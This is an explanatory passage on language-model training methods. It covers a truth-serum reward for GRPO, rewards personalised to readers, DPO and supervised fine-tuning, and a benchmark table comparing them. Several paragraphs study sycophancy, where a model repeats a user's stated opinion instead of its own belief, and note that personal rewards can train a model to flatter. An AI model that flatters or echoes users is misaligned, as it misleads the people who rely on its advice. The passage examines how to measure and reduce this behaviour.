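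The theory treats the responses as independent reports of the model's underlying belief. It also assumes that all responses rest on the same prior expectations, that no answer is impossible, and that each answer carries information about the others. It models sycophancy as a fixed chance that a response repeats the user's view instead of reporting the model's belief. Under these assumptions, Mytsyk and colleagues prove that in a large group a sycophantic answer has a lower expected reward than an honest one. They do not prove that GRPO training will reduce sycophancy. A group in which every response reverses the model's true belief would earn as much as an honest group.

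A 3-billion-parameter model was trained on true-or-false questions using the truth serum, with groups of 64. On 100 test questions, the share of answers that changed when a user stated an opinion fell from 23% to 4%, and accuracy when an opinion was stated rose from 80% to 93%. A GRPO run rewarded for correct answers cut the share to 5%, so the truth serum did about as well without an answer key. But results on other models were less consistent, and on three of the four the share changed little.

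The reason for the improvement is also unclear. Rewarding only the predictions still reduced the rate by 14 percentage points, compared with 19 for the full formula, although this part of the reward doesn't depend on the answer. Rewarding only the answers made the policy collapse into giving the same answer every time. Each result comes from a single run. The method also used about 80 times as much computation as supervised training on labelled examples, which reduced the rate to 1%.

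The formula needs answers that a program can count. A program could count how many replies about the brother recommend lending or refusing, but no two ferry stories are the same, so a developer would first have to sort them into categories. A surprisingly common recommendation might still not be a better one. Survey answers come from different people and reveal something about their opinions, whereas the answers in a GRPO group all come from one model, so at best they reveal what that model tends to believe, including its mistakes.

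### Training for one reader

A reward can represent a particular reader or group of readers if the scorer receives information about them. The score becomes r(x, y, u), where x is the prompt, y is the response and u describes the reader or readers. The same story can then score high for readers who like sad endings and low for those who like hopeful ones. GRPO works as before, but "better than the group average" now means better for these readers than the policy's current average response.

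Learning each reader's preferences separately takes a lot of data. Suppose a reader prefers quiet endings to dramatic ones in 60% of comparisons. To have an 80% chance of detecting that preference, a developer needs about 190 comparisons from that reader alone, or 1.9 million for 10,000 readers. The developer can reduce this by training one reward model for everybody and learning only a few numbers per reader, but the model can then represent a new reader only as a variation on the readers in its training data. Using a group's preferences instead of a person's requires less data from each member, but it reintroduces disagreement within the group.

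Personal rewards can also encourage flattery. Mytsyk and colleagues cite evidence that people often prefer an agreeable answer to a correct one, and that the effect is strongest when they ask for advice or discuss subjective or political questions. If the person with the brother already wants to lend the money, they may rate "You're being a generous sibling" above a useful warning. Averaging over other raters, who have no stake in the decision, dilutes this bias, but a reward trained only on this person's ratings would learn it in full. Asking the person again a month later, when they know how the loan turned out, would give a better but much slower signal.

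### Fixed pairs and chosen examples

Direct preference optimisation (DPO), the 2023 method that Whitfill and Slocum adapted to stated payments, needs no group average. It starts from the RLHF solution, π(y) = π_ref(y)·exp(r(y)/β)/Z. Solving this for the reward gives

r(y) = β·log(π(y) / π_ref(y)) + β·log Z

Z is the same for both responses to a prompt, so it cancels when one reward is subtracted from the other. DPO puts the remaining difference into the Bradley–Terry formula. If people preferred response w to response l, the loss is

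−log σ(β·log(π(w)/π_ref(w)) − β·log(π(l)/π_ref(l)))

where σ(z) = 1/(1 + exp(−z)). Training lowers the loss by raising the probability of w relative to l. "Better" simply means that somebody chose this response over that one.

A policy can learn directly from people's choices between pairs of responses, without a scorer that might misjudge its new responses. But the pairs stay the same while the policy changes. If the policy starts ending every ferry story with a moral, and no pair contains such an ending, nothing in the data directly discourages it. GRPO would sample and score those stories, which helps if the scorer recognises the problem.

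The loss also depends only on the relative change in the two probabilities, so it falls if the preferred story becomes half as likely and the rejected one a tenth as likely. The probability removed from both must go to other stories, which nobody has compared. A developer can periodically collect new pairs from the current policy, but each round needs new labels.

Supervised training is simpler still. It raises the probability of every token in a set of chosen examples, so the developer defines "better" by selecting them. It never shows the policy what is wrong with its own writing, and its results depend heavily on the examples. In Gurung and Lapata's study, a model trained directly on the chapters became repetitive, and readers preferred it to the original in 15% of comparisons. In the PrefBERT study, supervised training on the references lowered the average rating from GPT-4 from 3.59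 to 2.59. The researchers attribute the drop partly to the references, some of which were casual answers from Reddit.

Jiang, Wang and colleagues compared these approaches using cleaner references, all written by GPT-4o-mini. The figures are averages over five tests of open-ended answers and instruction-following. The training sets had 10,000 prompts unless the table gives another number.

| Starting model and training | 3B model | 7B model |
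|---|---|---|
| Base model, supervised | 26.7 | 36.3 |
| Base model, supervised, 100,000 examples | 30.5 | 38.5 |
| Base model, GRPO with a reward model | 28.8 | 37.3 |
| Base model, GRPO with RLPR's likelihood reward | 27.5 | 36.7 |
| Base model, GRPO with keyword and style checks | 31.1 | 39.8 |
| Instruction-trained model, no further training | 29.3 | 41.0 |
| Instruction-trained model, DPO | 33.1 | 44.0 |
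| Instruction-trained model, GRPO with a reward model | 33.7 | 44.5 |
| Instruction-trained model, GRPO with keyword and style checks | 36.4 | 46.4 |

GRPO with a reward model beat supervised training by one or two points when both used the same number of prompts, but supervised training scored higher when it had ten times as many examples. GRPO with random scores reached 11.0 and 12.6, barely above the untrained base models' 9.6 and 11.6, so the gains on these tests depended on the reward.

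DPO finished within about half a point of GRPO with a reward model, which suggests that sampling new responses during training added little here. But the two methods learned from different preferences. For DPO, GPT-4o-mini picked the best and worst of five responses from the starting model, while GRPO's reward model was trained on a separate preference dataset. A direct test would use the same human-labelled pairs to train both the DPO model and GRPO's reward model.

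The keyword and style checks did best in every column. On the 3-billion-parameter instruction-trained model, nearly half of their lead over the reward model came from IFEval, whose requirements resemble the style checks. GPT-4o-mini wrote the references and the checks and chose the keywords, so its outputs shaped the whole reward even though it judged no responses during training.
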